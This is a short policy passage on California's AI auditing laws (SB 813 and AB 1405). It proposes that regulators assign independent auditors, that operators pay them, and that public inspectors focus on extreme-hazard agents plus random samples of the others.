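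Two recent California laws prepare the state to use private auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November, the Governor also called for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Auditors who depend on an operator for repeat business may be reluctant to fail it, so the regulator should assign auditors and the operator should pay them. Public inspectors could then concentrate on extreme-hazard agents and a random sample of all other agents, including those their operators had placed in the lowest class.
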